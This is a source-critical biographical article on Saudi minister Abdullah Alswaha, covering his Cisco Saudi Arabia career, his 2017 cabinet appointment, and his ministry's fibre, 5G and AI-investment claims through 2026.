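# Abdullah Alswaha: from Cisco Saudi Arabia to Minister of Communications and Information Technology

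## Education and career at Cisco, 2005 to 2017

Abdullah bin Amer Alswaha is a Saudi engineer and government minister. In 2005 he joined the Saudi business of Cisco, an American maker of computer-networking equipment, and he became head of that business in May 2016. He has been Saudi Arabia's Minister of Communications and Information Technology since April 2017. He also chairs or helps direct several public bodies and state-backed companies, including the Saudi Space Agency and the AI company Humain. English-language sources spell his surname in various ways, including Al-Swaha and al-Sawahah.

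The ministry oversees the country's telecommunications and computing infrastructure and the growth of a workforce to run it. Much of this work serves Vision 2030, the plan that Saudi Arabia launched in April 2016 to make its economy less dependent on oil. According to MEED's *Microsoft, Cisco to support digital transformation plan*, the government's targets from that period included high-speed broadband in at least 90% of homes in dense cities, and in 66% elsewhere, within 15 years.

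Cisco sells the equipment such targets require, including switches and routers that carry data between computers, Wi-Fi systems, data-centre hardware and security products, along with support services. A large ministry needs these to connect its offices across the country and to store and protect its records. In a 2015 interview with Arab News, Mohammed Alabbadi, who then ran Cisco's Saudi business, named the interior and education ministries among its most important accounts, alongside the telecom operators STC and Mobily and the chemicals company SABIC. Cisco had also installed Wi-Fi on 16 campuses of the University of Dammam and was planning three data centres with STC. The Saudi business had just under 250 employees. A manager who rose through it would have known the Saudi state as a customer long before joining the government.

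Most of what circulates about Alswaha's life before government comes from *Minister of Communications & Information Technology*, the short official biography on the website of the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. *Mr. Abdullah Alswaha*, a speaker page from the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, and *H.E. Abdullah Alswaha*, which King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) published for a conference, repeat an earlier version almost word for word. *Abdullah al-Sawahah* (2025), from the Saudi online encyclopedia Saudipedia, has more detail but lists the ministry as a source. Agreement among these profiles is therefore not independent confirmation. Cisco's own documents from 2015 and 2016 are stronger evidence because the company wrote them before Alswaha held any ministerial post, though it also had reasons to describe its own manager favorably.

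### Education

According to his official biography, Alswaha has a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Dhahran, in eastern Saudi Arabia, and another in computer science from the University of Washington in Seattle. Saudipedia puts them in that order, but neither profile gives a year for either degree.

Arab News' profile *FaceOf* (2018) names the same two universities but gives the first degree as "computer science and communications engineering". The difference could come from translation, or from someone naming a specialism instead of a department. Arab News' *Who's Who* (2021) repeats this wording. Cisco's speaker biography from May 2016 mentions only an "engineering and computer science background", which supports the two fields but does not confirm the universities or the exact name of the first degree.

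Alswaha also took executive courses at Harvard Business School, in subjects Cisco listed as finance, economics, business analytics and disruptive strategy. Such courses are short programmes for working managers and do not normally lead to a degree. Arab News reports that he also took courses at Duke University but gives no subject or date, and the official biography does not mention them.

### From regional manager to managing director

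Arab News has the fullest account of Alswaha's years at Cisco. It reports that he was first a regional manager, then operations manager, and finally a vice president, all between 2005 and 2017, but it does not date the steps in between. According to Cisco's *Keynote Speakers*, the page with his 2016 speaker biography, he had overseen engineering, the public sector, commercial customers, service providers (the telecom operators), the "channel" (the resellers through which Cisco sells much of its equipment) and country operations. Together these cover nearly everything a national sales organisation does. Cisco also credited him with more than a decade in the industry, which fits a start in 2005.

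Arab News is the only source for Alswaha's vice presidency at Cisco. The company's documents from 2016 call him managing director, and the vice president in charge of the whole Middle East was Mike Weston. Large American companies often give senior managers a grade as well as a job title, so Alswaha may have been a vice president by grade and managing director by job title.

In February 2015 Cisco appointed Alabbadi general manager for Saudi Arabia, after he had been acting general manager for several months, according to Saudi Gazette's *Cisco installs new general manager for Saudi Arabia* (2015). Alabbadi had joined the company in 2000 and had run its Saudi public-sector team since 2012. Alswaha took over in May 2016. By the middle of that month he was signing invitations to Cisco's customer conference in Riyadh as "Managing Director of Saudi Arabia".

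Alswaha's official biography gives his title as Chief Executive Officer of Cisco Saudi Arabia, and Saudipedia gives it as "General Manager and CEO". These titles and "managing director" all describe the same job, running Cisco's Saudi business. Chuck Robbins was chief executive of Cisco as a whole at the time. When Alswaha left for government, Cisco again used the title "managing director" for his successor, according to Arab News' *Cisco Saudi Arabia appoints Haytham Al-Ohali as managing director*.

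He held the job for about a year at most. The ministry says that under his leadership the company "consolidated its position as the leading digitization partner" in the country and the region, but it offers no market share or ranking as evidence. In 2015 Alabbadi described becoming the leading IT company in Saudi Arabia as a goal Cisco was still working towards, and the 2016 speaker biography presents being number one as the unit's vision. Cisco may have led in a narrower market, such as network equipment. But eleven or twelve months is a short time to consolidate a market position, and whatever position the company had in 2017 owed a good deal to earlier managers.

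The ministry's account also gives a larger scale than Cisco's. In 2016 Cisco described its Saudi unit as a "multimillion organization", without naming a currency. The ministry writes that Alswaha "built multi-billion riyal, high-performing organizations in the private and public sector". Both descriptions can be true, because a riyal is worth a little over a quarter of a dollar and the ministry's description also covers his government work.

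### The memorandum of June 2016

Within weeks of Alswaha's promotion to managing director, Mohammed bin Salman visited the United States in June 2016. He was then deputy crown prince and the chief sponsor of Vision 2030. Sigurd Neubauer wrote during the trip that its purpose was to discuss security cooperation and the plan to diversify the Saudi economy, and that the prince would visit Silicon Valley after Washington. In California the prince met Alswaha, Robbins and Cisco's executive chairman, John Chambers. Cisco then signed a memorandum of understanding with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce and Investment, according to a company press release of 24 June carried by Zawya (2016). *Saudi Arabia signs digital transformation MoU with Cisco* (2016), published by the Saudi financial news site Argaam, dates the signing to Monday, 20 June.

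Accounts differ slightly on who signed for the Saudi side. Saudi Gazette reported that the prince met executives and signed memorandums with both Microsoft and Cisco. Cisco wrote in a later brochure that the minister of commerce and investment signed, with the prince present. Cisco's version is more specific and matches its press release, which names that ministry as the other party and quotes its minister, Majid Al-Qasabi. Neither account names who signed for Cisco. The record shows that Alswaha attended the meeting and supplied a statement. The ministry he later ran was not a party to the agreement.

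Cisco described the memorandum of understanding as a framework for finding joint projects in national IT infrastructure, business innovation, start-ups, and research and education. It promised to share its expertise in digital government, connected healthcare and education with the kingdom. It also promised to take "a leading role" in developing the country's infrastructure, help raise digital skills, and help align investment with government priorities. A memorandum of understanding normally records what two sides intend to do and doesn't commit either to buying anything. The press release gives no contract value, deadline or amount that Cisco would invest.

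In the release, Alswaha said on Cisco's behalf that the company had worked in Saudi Arabia for nearly 20 years and had committed itself to long-term programmes that supported growth and brought more Saudis into the workforce. He added that its "country digitization acceleration program" would "unlock unprecedented opportunities". The programme is a standing Cisco strategy of long-term agreements with national governments. Under these agreements, Cisco helps plan a country's digital projects, which also leaves it well placed to supply the equipment for them.

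In the announcement, Cisco said that digitization represented a "$124.1 billion value opportunity" for Saudi Arabia over ten years, or more than 0.27% in additional GDP growth. The estimate came from Cisco's own "Digital Value at Stake" analysis, which drew on examples of use in the public and private sectors. It is a forecast of benefits to the whole economy if the country adopts the technology, not an investment or the value of a deal. The two figures are roughly consistent if the extra growth recurs every year. In an economy of about $650 billion, an extra 0.27 percentage points a year would add up to about $100 billion over a decade, before counting any ordinary growth. The release does not explain the method, and networks and sensors may not produce that growth. Cisco had products to sell in the areas it picked out as most promising, which were connectivity, security, smart cities and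 the "Internet of Things" (everyday objects with sensors and network links).

Cisco had published a similar estimate a year earlier. Alabbadi told Arab News in 2015 that the "Internet of Everything", the company's name for connecting people, data and objects, could generate SR59.1 billion for the Saudi public sector over a decade. The newspaper converted this to $14.3 billion. Marcopolis' *The Internet of Everything could generate US$15.8bn of value for Saudi Arabia* gives $15.8 billion, which matches the riyal's fixed exchange rate. The 2016 figure is almost eight times as large, but it also covers private business, so the two estimates do not show that the opportunity had grown.

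Chambers told Asharq Al-Awsat later in 2016 that the June meeting had been very productive. Some work followed. Cisco's *Digital transformation towards achieving national vision 2030 and NTP 2020* groups the company's projects with the kingdom into four domains, including talent and business innovation, digital platforms, and national infrastructure. It also reports that Cisco brought a virtual-classroom system to the country with the education ministry and a telemedicine system with the health ministry. These are Cisco's own accounts, and they do not separate what Alswaha started from what his successor carried out.

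### Rank, awards and advisory work

Arab News wrote in profiles from 2018 and 2021 that Cisco Saudi Arabia "ranks fifth in Cisco's global operations", without giving the measure or the year. Alabbadi, asked in 2015 about the Saudi share of Cisco's revenue, declined to break down the figures but called the business one of the four largest in the company's "Emerging Theatre", its grouping of developing markets. To rank fifth worldwide by sales, the Saudi business would also have had to outsell nearly all of Cisco's units in rich countries, which seems unlikely. The ranking might instead refer to growth or to a regional list. Alabbadi's comment does support the idea that Saudi Arabia was one of Cisco's larger emerging markets.

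Saudipedia lists three sets of awards: "Technology Person of the Year" from ITP, a publisher of trade magazines, for 2013 to 2016; a Cisco award as best leader in the Middle East for 2012 and 2013; and a "Chairman's Award" for best CEO in 2016. Cisco's speaker biography of May 2016 mentions none of them, although it mentions his conference speeches and his seat on a technology advisory board at Prince Mohammad Bin Fahd University. The omission proves little, because speaker biographies often leave things out. Saudipedia is the only source found for the awards, and its information quite possibly came from the ministry. The board seat is better supported, because Saudipedia lists it too.

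Saudipedia also reports that Alswaha worked from 2005 to 2010 as a technical and executive adviser to the ministries of defence, interior, education, health, justice, and communications and information technology. Those were his first five years at Cisco, and the entry does not say who employed him as an adviser. Arab News only loosely corroborates the advisory work, crediting him in 2021 with experience in "executive and digital consulting". The work was plausibly part of his Cisco job, since engineers and account managers at a network supplier spend much of their time advising customers on what to build, and at least two of the six ministries were major Cisco accounts by 2015. If so, he was advising the ministries as a supplier's employee, and these years were not early government service.

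### Ubieva and the "first" health app

The last claim, from the official biography, is that Alswaha set up Ubieva, an incubator for social entrepreneurs, which later brought out "the first mobile health app in the Middle East". This claim has the most evidence from outside government, and that evidence changes it considerably. Cisco's 2016 biography also credits him with founding an incubator for education and healthcare but does not name it.

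The app was Cura, which lets patients consult doctors by text, voice note and video. *Cura connects Saudis with specialists* (2016), an article on Wamda, a news site that covers start-ups in the Arab world, traces the app to Alswaha's difficulty getting an appointment for an ear infection. He founded Cura in 2015 with two friends, Wael Kableh and Mohammad Zekrallah, and was its only investor as of June 2016. The app then had 80 doctors and 5,000 users and did not yet charge. The article does not mention Cisco, but it names the parent company (as "Ubeiva"), which links its Alswaha to the minister. It came out in the same month as the Cisco memorandum, so he was funding a telemedicine start-up while running a business that had just promised the kingdom its expertise in connected healthcare.

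Wamda describes Ubieva as a holding company that the three founders had created to invest in technology products. Unlike most incubators, which support several young companies, it had only one product at the time, the founders' own app, Cura.

Cura was also not the first of its kind. Wamda listed Altibbi and Doctoruna in the United Arab Emirates, Vezeeta and two others in Egypt, Meddy in Qatar and Tebcare in Gaza, all offering online bookings or consultations. Ubieva's own claims were narrower than the ministry's. On the App Store, it advertises *Cura for doctors كيورا للأطباء* as the first app in the Middle East with which a doctor can easily create an "e-clinic". In a 2021 press release that Zawya published, Cura called itself the first Saudi-based platform for on-demand online health services. Either claim may be right.

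Later accounts of the company omit Alswaha. According to the 2021 release, two software engineers, Wael Kabli (spelled Kableh by Wamda) and Zekrallah, established Cura in 2016. In *Cura*, a Stanford business-school case study, Siegel (2021) also describes two entrepreneurs and gives the year as 2016. KAUST's *Entrepreneurship World Cup* omits the ear infection too, and traces the idea to a night when Kabli's daughter needed a prescription. Wamda's version deserves more weight on the founding because its reporter wrote within about a year of the event and quoted both of the other founders, and because the App Store listing carries a 2015 copyright in Ubieva's name. The later accounts are probably more reliable on who built the company afterwards. By 2021 Cura had some 4,500 doctors on its platform and had just raised SR15 million from the technology company Elm and from Wa'ed, the entrepreneurship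 arm of the state oil company Saudi Aramco. The release announcing that investment does not mention what became of Alswaha's original stake.

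## The move into government and the royal order of April 2017

Before he became a minister, Alswaha ran a government office that promoted digital projects across the public sector. This is the least documented part of his career, and sources give different titles for the job. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT) says in its official biography that he was Chief Digital Officer of the Kingdom. Arab News wrote in 2018 that he had been director-general of the digital transformation office at the Ministry of Economy and Planning, and Saudipedia calls him "General Supervisor" of the Kingdom's Digital Transformation Office. All three titles probably refer to the same job.

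### The digital transformation office

For at least a decade, Saudi ministries had been putting their services online, often through companies closely tied to them. Oxford Business Group's *Digital arms* describes several of these companies. Elm worked for the interior ministry and let employers complete passport procedures for foreign staff online. Thiqah built services around the commerce ministry's company register, and Takamol ran training and teleworking programmes for the labour ministry. Some of these services worked well, but the ministries often planned them in isolation. A central office could set common priorities and build what every ministry needed, such as a single way for people to identify themselves online. Arab News describes Alswaha's task there broadly, as speeding up Vision 2030 through digital infrastructure.

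The office may have been an early form of the National Digitization Unit, a government agency also called the National Digital Transformation Unit. According to *National Digital Transformation Unit*, an entry in a 2019 contest run by ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the unit began inside the Ministry of Economy and Planning and later became a separate body with an annual budget of $34 million. The entry gives 2016 as the start date, while Oxford Business Group gives 2017, which may be when the unit became independent. The ministry, purpose and period all match Alswaha's office, but the entry mentions neither him nor an earlier office, so the link is an inference. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Digital Authority to Augment Investment in Govt Technology* later describes him as the unit's chairman, but this is weak support because he was a minister by then and could have received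 the chair with that post.

According to his official biography, Alswaha led work in this job on a digital identity system for the whole country, and he also promoted open data and encouraged digital entrepreneurs. He was still at Cisco in late June 2016 and joined the cabinet on 22 April 2017, so he had at most ten months for all three unless he held both jobs at once.

A digital identity lets people prove to a government website who they are. Alswaha may have started the digital identity scheme or settled its design, but he left the office before it was finished. Six months later, in October 2017, *National Digitization Unit to put citizens first and increase customer satisfaction* (Damanhouri, 2017) listed digital identity and shared data among the parts of the national strategy still in development.

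Open data means publishing government datasets in formats that anyone can reuse. The biography claims only that he promoted it, which he could more plausibly have done in a few months. The government already had an open data portal, and Oxford Business Group reports that by the end of 2017 the new unit had signed an agreement with the consultancy NXN to build on it.

The best-known entrepreneurship project, FekraTech, also came after his time in the office. It was a competition for citizens to propose digital solutions to public problems, beginning with health. The organisers accepted entries in October and November 2017 and chose winners in January 2018, offering seed money, mentoring or office space. Some of the planning may date from Alswaha's months in charge. It is therefore plausible that he led work on all three credited projects, and the official biography doesn't strictly claim more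 than that.

### When Alswaha left Cisco

None of the sources gives the date when Alswaha left Cisco or started the government job. The official biography places his time at Cisco before his time on "the Saudi Vision 2030 team". Arab News has him at Cisco until 2017. If both are right, he spent less than four months in the government job before becoming minister, which makes the official credit for his work there look more generous.

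Cisco's own announcement complicates this sequence. On 9 June 2017, about seven weeks after Alswaha joined the cabinet, the company named Haytham Al-Ohali managing director for Saudi Arabia. The announcement, which Arab News carried, presents Al-Ohali as the successor to Alswaha, "who has recently been appointed" minister. It doesn't mention a government job between Alswaha's Cisco and cabinet posts, or an interim head of the business.

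Cisco may have left the position open, or given it to a stand-in, for some months after Alswaha went to the planning ministry. Alswaha may have kept his Cisco title while working for the government, perhaps on loan from the company. Or Cisco may have mentioned only the more prestigious of his two new jobs. The record does not show which of these happened, so it is unclear whether his Cisco and government jobs overlapped. An overlap would have meant that the head of a major supplier was also directing the government's digital planning, but no source reports this.

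### The orders of 22 April 2017

King Salman appointed Alswaha minister of communications and information technology in a series of royal orders that state television announced on 22 April 2017. According to Arab News' *Saudi Royal decree announces new appointments, restores benefits to government employees* (2017), Alswaha replaced Mohammed Al-Suwaiyel. The king also replaced the minister of culture and information, Adel Al-Toraifi, with Awwad Al-Awwad, who had been ambassador to Germany.

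Khaled Al-Araj, the civil service minister, was the third minister removed. MEED's *Saudi king reverses pay cuts and replaces ministers* (2017) reported that a committee of ministers would investigate Al-Araj, who had reportedly employed his son on an inflated salary. Essam bin Saeed, a minister of state, temporarily took over the ministry. The investigation did not concern Al-Suwaiyel, and the press reports give no reason for his removal.

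Other parts of the orders drew more attention. The king sent one of his sons, the air force pilot Prince Khaled bin Salman, to Washington as ambassador. He made another son, Prince Abdulaziz, minister of state for energy affairs and replaced the head of the army. He also restored the allowances and bonuses of civil servants and soldiers, which the government had cut in September 2016 to save money while oil was cheap. According to DW's *Saudi king fires ministers, scraps pay cuts* (2017), Mohammed bin Salman had recommended the change, and a government spokesman justified it by citing better budget figures for the first quarter. DW reported that the government employed about two-thirds of working Saudis.

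The new communications minister was not yet well known. Saudi Gazette's *King Salman makes key appointments, reshuffles Cabinet* (2017) called him "Muhammad Al-Sawaha", perhaps confusing his first name with his predecessor's, and MEED called him "Abdullah bin Ammar al-Sawahlah".

The order dates from 22 April, but some profiles date the appointment to 23 April, probably because the orders came late in the day. Saudi Gazette placed them on "Saturday night", and Eye of Riyadh's *Saudi Arabia announces new information minister* (2017) is time-stamped 12:11 am on Sunday. Much of the coverage is therefore dated 23 April, and later writers could easily have copied that date. Sunday is also the first day of the Saudi working week, so 23 April may have been Alswaha's first day in office.

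### Why the king chose Alswaha

Al-Suwaiyel, a scientist and public administrator, was 66 and had been minister since January 2015. He had earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Southern California in 1979, specializing in algorithms, and had been dean of computer science and engineering at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, where Alswaha also studied. He later worked at King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, the national research agency, which he led from 2007 to 2015. From 2003 to 2007 he was governor of the telecommunications regulator.

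Alswaha had spent about twelve years at Cisco, where he oversaw sales to the telecom operators that Al-Suwaiyel had regulated. He had no doctorate and had never run a large public institution. Al-Suwaiyel, the minister he replaced, had deeper academic training in computing, so the king presumably chose Alswaha for other reasons. Alswaha's advantages were recent commercial experience, familiarity with foreign technology companies and some time working on Vision 2030.

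*Rising Son* (2017), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, argues that the orders helped Mohammed bin Salman politically. He was then second in line to the throne, behind his cousin Mohammed bin Nayef, the crown prince and interior minister. According to the commentary, restoring the allowances repaired Mohammed bin Salman's popularity, since the cuts were part of his reform programme, and the appointments strengthened his position against his cousin. Prince Khaled, his full brother, would give him a direct channel to the Trump administration. A nephew became deputy governor of the oil-rich Eastern Province, whose governor was the crown prince's brother. A close aide took charge of a national security body that could encroach on the interior ministry's work. The commentary argues that together the changes created the impression of a "soft coup".

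The commentary adds that the orders promoted a younger generation in the royal family and the state, whose loyalty was "by all accounts" to Mohammed bin Salman. Events soon bore out its main point when the king made him crown prince in his cousin's place in June 2017. But the commentary does not name Alswaha or discuss his ministry, and nearly all its examples come from diplomacy, security and the provinces. Alswaha does fit the description of the new generation. He had met the prince in 2016 and had since worked on Vision 2030, so the prince had reason to know of him. But this is little evidence of personal loyalty, and it doesn't show that the prince chose him.

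A simpler explanation is that the government wanted people who had already built or sold digital services. The appointment of Majid Al-Bawardi as deputy minister of commerce and investment in the same orders supports this. According to the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, he had most recently been chief executive of Thiqah, the company that had developed the ministry's services since 2012. Like Alswaha, he moved from supplying the state to helping run part of it, although Thiqah was itself state-owned.

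The two explanations are compatible. Mohammed bin Salman's standing depended partly on whether Vision 2030 worked, so he had political reasons to want capable technical managers in the ministries. For Alswaha's post, the evidence for the practical explanation is more direct, since his experience matched the work, while the political explanation rests on the pattern of the other appointments.

### Cisco and the ministry after 2017

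Al-Ohali followed Alswaha as head of Cisco's Saudi business and later into government. According to MCIT's *Vice Minister At Ministry of Communications & Information Technology*, he joined Cisco in 2006 after three years at a foundation that promoted computer literacy, and he became vice minister in 2018. At Cisco he had worked with customers in education, healthcare, national security and defence.

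Al-Ohali moved into government in the middle of 2018. Arab News' *Cisco Connect 2018 highlights opportunities presented by Saudi digital acceleration* (2018) still calls him managing director in its report on a Cisco conference in Jeddah on 27 and 28 March. Cisco named Salman Faqeeh to replace him in October, according to Argaam's *Cisco Saudi Arabia appoints new managing director* (2018). By then he was already vice minister. In May 2025 Al-Ohali also became acting governor of CST, the sector's regulator.

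So from 2018 the minister and the vice minister were both former heads of Cisco's Saudi business, who had held that job in succession. Managers from other companies have also joined the ministry. MCIT's *Deputy minister for Telecom and infrastructure* describes Deputy Minister Abdulrahman AlMufadda, who had been chief technology and operations officer at the telecom operator Zain Saudi Arabia. Cisco later filled its own top Saudi job from outside the company. MEA Tech Watch's *Cisco Names Bader Almadi Vice President for Saudi Arabia* reports that Almadi had previously run Google Cloud's Saudi business.

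Cisco continued to do business with the Saudi state while Alswaha was minister. On 13 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Riyadh, Cisco (2025) announced that it would help build AI infrastructure for the newly launched Humain. The plan covered networking equipment, servers and security software over several years. Cisco also planned an AI institute at KAUST and a Saudi base for Meraki, its service for managing networks over the internet. It promised to train 500,000 people for free over five years, in subjects including AI and cybersecurity. It said its training academy had already taught more than 401,000 people in the country.

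In the release, Alswaha thanked Cisco for its "continued partnership" and called the investment "a major step forward in scaling world-class AI infrastructure". The release identifies him only as minister, but his official biography now also lists him as a board member of Humain, the company Cisco was partnering with.

According to the same release, the digitization programme that Cisco had promoted with the 2016 memorandum included 23 projects in healthcare, education, smart cities and government. The release also mentions plans for local manufacturing, but Cisco said in a separate release that the initial phase would consist of preparing and delivering orders for wireless products.

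Alswaha met Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, again in October 2025 at an investment conference. According to MCIT's *Saudi Minister of Communications Meets with Cisco, Oracle Chiefs* (2025), they discussed Cisco's Saudi projects, communication networks and the training of Saudi specialists. He met separately with Oracle's co-chief executive, Mike Sicilia, to discuss data centres and cloud platforms. Regular contact with large American suppliers is part of the minister's job, so the meeting with Robbins is not by itself a sign of special treatment for a former employer.

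An outsider could not judge whether the career ties affected Cisco's business without knowing how the government chose its suppliers. Mohammed Kehail, managing director of the Saudi company Qudra Tech, told Oxford Business Group that government contracts dominated the Saudi technology market and that the procedure for winning them had historically been "opaque", though it was changing. He was describing the whole sector and did not mention Cisco or Alswaha. Cisco's May 2025 announcement gives no contract price for the Humain work and no account of how Humain chose Cisco.

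## Work as minister and public statements on AI, 2017 to 2026

In his first years as minister, Alswaha worked mostly on telecommunications networks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, he announced $3 billion for 5G and for fibre-optic lines to two million homes.

### Fibre, 5G and digital government

According to Arab News' *Number of homes connected to fiber optic in Saudi Arabia rises 260%* (2026), fibre covered 1.59 million homes in 2017 and 5.8 million at the end of 2025. MCIT's *Annual Report 2019* puts the 2019 figure at more than 3 million. If Alswaha's fibre promise meant two million homes in total, the country passed that mark within two years. If he meant two million more than in 2017, it needed about 3.6 million and may have taken longer. Neither source gives the cost of the work or the operators' share of it, so it is unclear how much of the $3 billion was spent.

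A home counts as covered if a line is available, even if no one subscribes. At a press conference in August 2026, Alswaha acknowledged that subscriptions were below expectations and urged families to sign up, according to People Matters' *Saudi Arabia to introduce Freedom of Information Law*. The same article puts fibre "penetration" at 32%, while the ministry gave 53% in 2019, when far fewer homes had access. The two percentages cannot measure the same thing. The 53% probably describes coverage in cities, and the 32% the share of homes that subscribe.

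The ministry counted over 5,400 5G towers in more than 30 cities by the end of 2019. Average mobile internet speed rose that year from 29 to 56 megabits per second, which the ministry said moved Saudi Arabia from 51st to 13th in the world.

The National Digital Transformation Unit handled projects that involved several ministries. Its origins at the planning ministry overlap with Alswaha's earlier job. In Buzz's *The digital transformation of The Kingdom*, an interview from about 2018, Alswaha called the unit the "execution arm" of a national committee on digitization. The committee set the strategy, and the unit then worked with each government body and found private companies as partners.

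The ministry's 2019 report shows some results of this wider effort. A single login for government websites worked with 101 public bodies, and a new national portal offered 3,300 services. The ministry also reported saving SR800 million (about $213 million) by reviewing other bodies' IT projects. The report's summary credits these results to the ministry and does not separate out the unit's work.

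### Early views on data and openness

In Oxford Business Group's *Abdullah Alswaha, Minister of Communication and Information Technology (MCIT)*, an interview for a 2018 report on Saudi Arabia, Alswaha called big data "the oil of the digital economy". He wanted the government to analyse its records to improve policy and services, and to open data to companies through a national platform. He also said that the country was "committed to full transparency", and that digital services would let citizens take part in policymaking and comment on state services.

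His idea of openness was largely commercial. Entrepreneurs would use public data to build products, and private companies would lead on investment while the ministry set the rules. He told Buzz that visitors who come for the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, were a source of "a huge amount of data" and an opportunity for data science. Neither interview covers limits on how officials use personal data, or whether citizens could demand documents the government preferred to withhold.

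### LEAP 2025: announcements and spending

By 2025 AI had become Alswaha's main subject. LEAP is a yearly technology conference in Riyadh that his ministry helps organise, and in his opening speech in February 2025 he announced $14.9 billion of investment. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) lists ten deals behind the figure but attaches a price to only six:

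| Companies | Announced sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alat and Lenovo | $2 billion | Manufacturing centre for AI and robotics |
| Groq and Aramco Digital | $1.5 billion | Cloud computing for AI |
| Salesforce | $500 million | Expansion of its cloud platform |
| Databricks | $300 million | Data and AI tools for developers |
| Tencent Cloud | $150 million | First cloud region in the Middle East |
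| SambaNova | $140 million | AI infrastructure |

These add up to about $4.6 billion. The other $10.3 billion must come from deals the ministry listed without a price, such as a plan by the investment firm KKR and Gulf Data Hub for 300 megawatts of data centres, or from deals missing from the list.

Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces $14.9bn investment deals in LEAP 2025* (2025) reports that Databricks would spread its $300 million over five years. In February the ministry wrote that Salesforce's $500 million would expand its cloud platform, but by September MCIT's *Saudi Arabia's Intelligent Era* (2025) described the same amount as an investment "to train 30,000 Saudis by 2030".

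Cabral (2025), in *Leap 2025*, more accurately called the sums pledges. He reported another $7.4 billion on the second day, including $5 billion for a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea. The developer, DataVolt, expected to open it in 2028. None of these accounts gives a figure for money spent.

Data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the centres can draw, is a better guide to what companies have built. Alswaha said in February 2026 that capacity had grown from under 80 megawatts to more than 440, according to MCIT (2026), and by July his figure was 467. The data centres announced over those two days at LEAP 2025 alone would have more than 1,900 megawatts, about four times everything operating in the country some 17 months later. Most of that capacity did not yet exist, but this does not mean that the pledges failed, because large data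 centres take years to build.

Alswaha also said at LEAP that technology jobs had risen from 150,000 in 2021 to 381,000 in 2024, but he gave no source. In the Buzz interview, about three years before 2021, he had said that the sector employed 200,000 "knowledge workers". Either the sector lost a quarter of its jobs by 2021, which he has not suggested, or the two figures are based on different definitions. If the definition also changed after 2021, part of the increase is not new employment.

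The growth in women's share of the workforce is better supported, because the ministry published figures during the period. Women made up 13.2% of the communications and IT workforce in 2018 and 14.5% in 2019. By July 2026 Alswaha put their share at 35%. These figures all come from the government, but they show that most of the rise came after 2019.

### The visits and press conference of 2026

In 2026 Alswaha spent much of his time promoting Saudi Arabia as a place to run AI. On 8 July he opened LEAP East, a new Hong Kong edition of the LEAP conference. According to MCIT's *Communications Minister at LEAP East* (2026), he said the country was building 6.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2034, including 3 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 target is more than six times the country's capacity in July 2026. He named ByteDance, Lenovo and Tencent as companies from the East that were already investing.

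He then went to South Korea with Haytham Al-Ohali, his former Cisco colleague, who now heads the regulator CST. MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia and South Korea Strengthen AI and Digital Economy Partnership* (2026) reports talks with the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, on AI and semiconductors, and with the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, on digital identity and the use of AI in public services. Alswaha also discussed Saudi start-ups with the head of the investment firm APL Ventures. The article mentions no signed contract or sum of money.

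On 30 August, the day before that year's LEAP opened in Riyadh, Alswaha held a government press conference. He valued the digital economy at SR522 billion (about $139 billion) and put its jobs at about 410,000. Okaz (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reported that the country had also trained about 30,000 people in AI. Alswaha said the digital economy had grown by 75% since the launch of Vision 2030 ten years earlier, but in Hong Kong he had given the same figure for growth over the previous eight years.

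He also said that the gap in access to telecommunications had narrowed from 50% to 1%, and the gap in service quality from 15% to 5%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Communications Minister* (2026). The article does not explain how the ministry measures either gap. It states that the crown prince follows complaints and service levels through regular reports, so Alswaha's superior judges him on these figures.

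Al Watan's *السواحه يبحث بوادي السيليكون شراكات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that in September he met Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital in Silicon Valley. He wanted both firms to invest more in Saudi start-ups and to connect the companies they own to computing capacity at Humain, where he is a board member. The next day he discussed similar cooperation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Communications Minister Strengthens Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships, Expands Computing Infrastructure*.

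On 11 September, still in Silicon Valley, he presented a larger plan. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) put it at over 14 gigawatts of computing capacity, twice the figure from Hong Kong two months earlier. The government may have expanded its plans over the summer, or the larger figure may cover a longer period or include projects that companies have proposed but not begun. Until the ministry explains the difference, the Hong Kong figure is more useful because it comes with dates.

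Alyaum's *السواحة* (2026), published on 9 November, reports that Alswaha said in Doha that month that Saudi Arabia was building international partnerships for a digital future open to everyone.

### Alswaha's case for AI

Alswaha's case for investing in Saudi Arabia is that it can supply companies with "compute, customers, and capital". At Davos in January 2026 he added energy, land and long-term planning, according to Leaders MENA's *WEF 2026* (2026). Cheap energy and open land are advantages for data centres, which need a great deal of both. But the country still has to import the most advanced chips, so the plan also depends on foreign suppliers and the governments that control their exports.

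His second argument is about fairness. In a Geneva speech reported in MCIT's *Saudi Minister Alswaha Stresses the Importance of Decisive Action, International Cooperation* (2025), he divided modern technology into three periods. The analog era took more than a century to connect 800 million people. The digital era connected 5.5 billion in 50 years but left out 2.6 billion. In the AI era, he said, people lack computing power, data and algorithms, and the result is an "existential gap". He was describing unequal access, though people who study AI often use "existential" for threats to human survival.

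At LEAP 2025 he compared being left behind in the AI era to going without "oxygen, water and food". In July 2026, at the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he called for the world to recognise access to AI as a human right, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps, Benefit Humanity* (2026). He objected to the concentration of data centres and advanced models in a few countries, and said Saudi Arabia would develop language models for people whom existing ones serve poorly.

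The two arguments support each other, perhaps too conveniently, since Saudi Arabia has computing power to sell to any poorer countries that need it. Renting capacity in Riyadh could well be cheaper for them than building their own, and a larger supply would help. But they would still depend on someone else's machines, and computing would still be concentrated, though in somewhat more countries. By Alswaha's figures, Saudi Arabia already has 47% of the data-centre capacity in the Middle East and North Africa.

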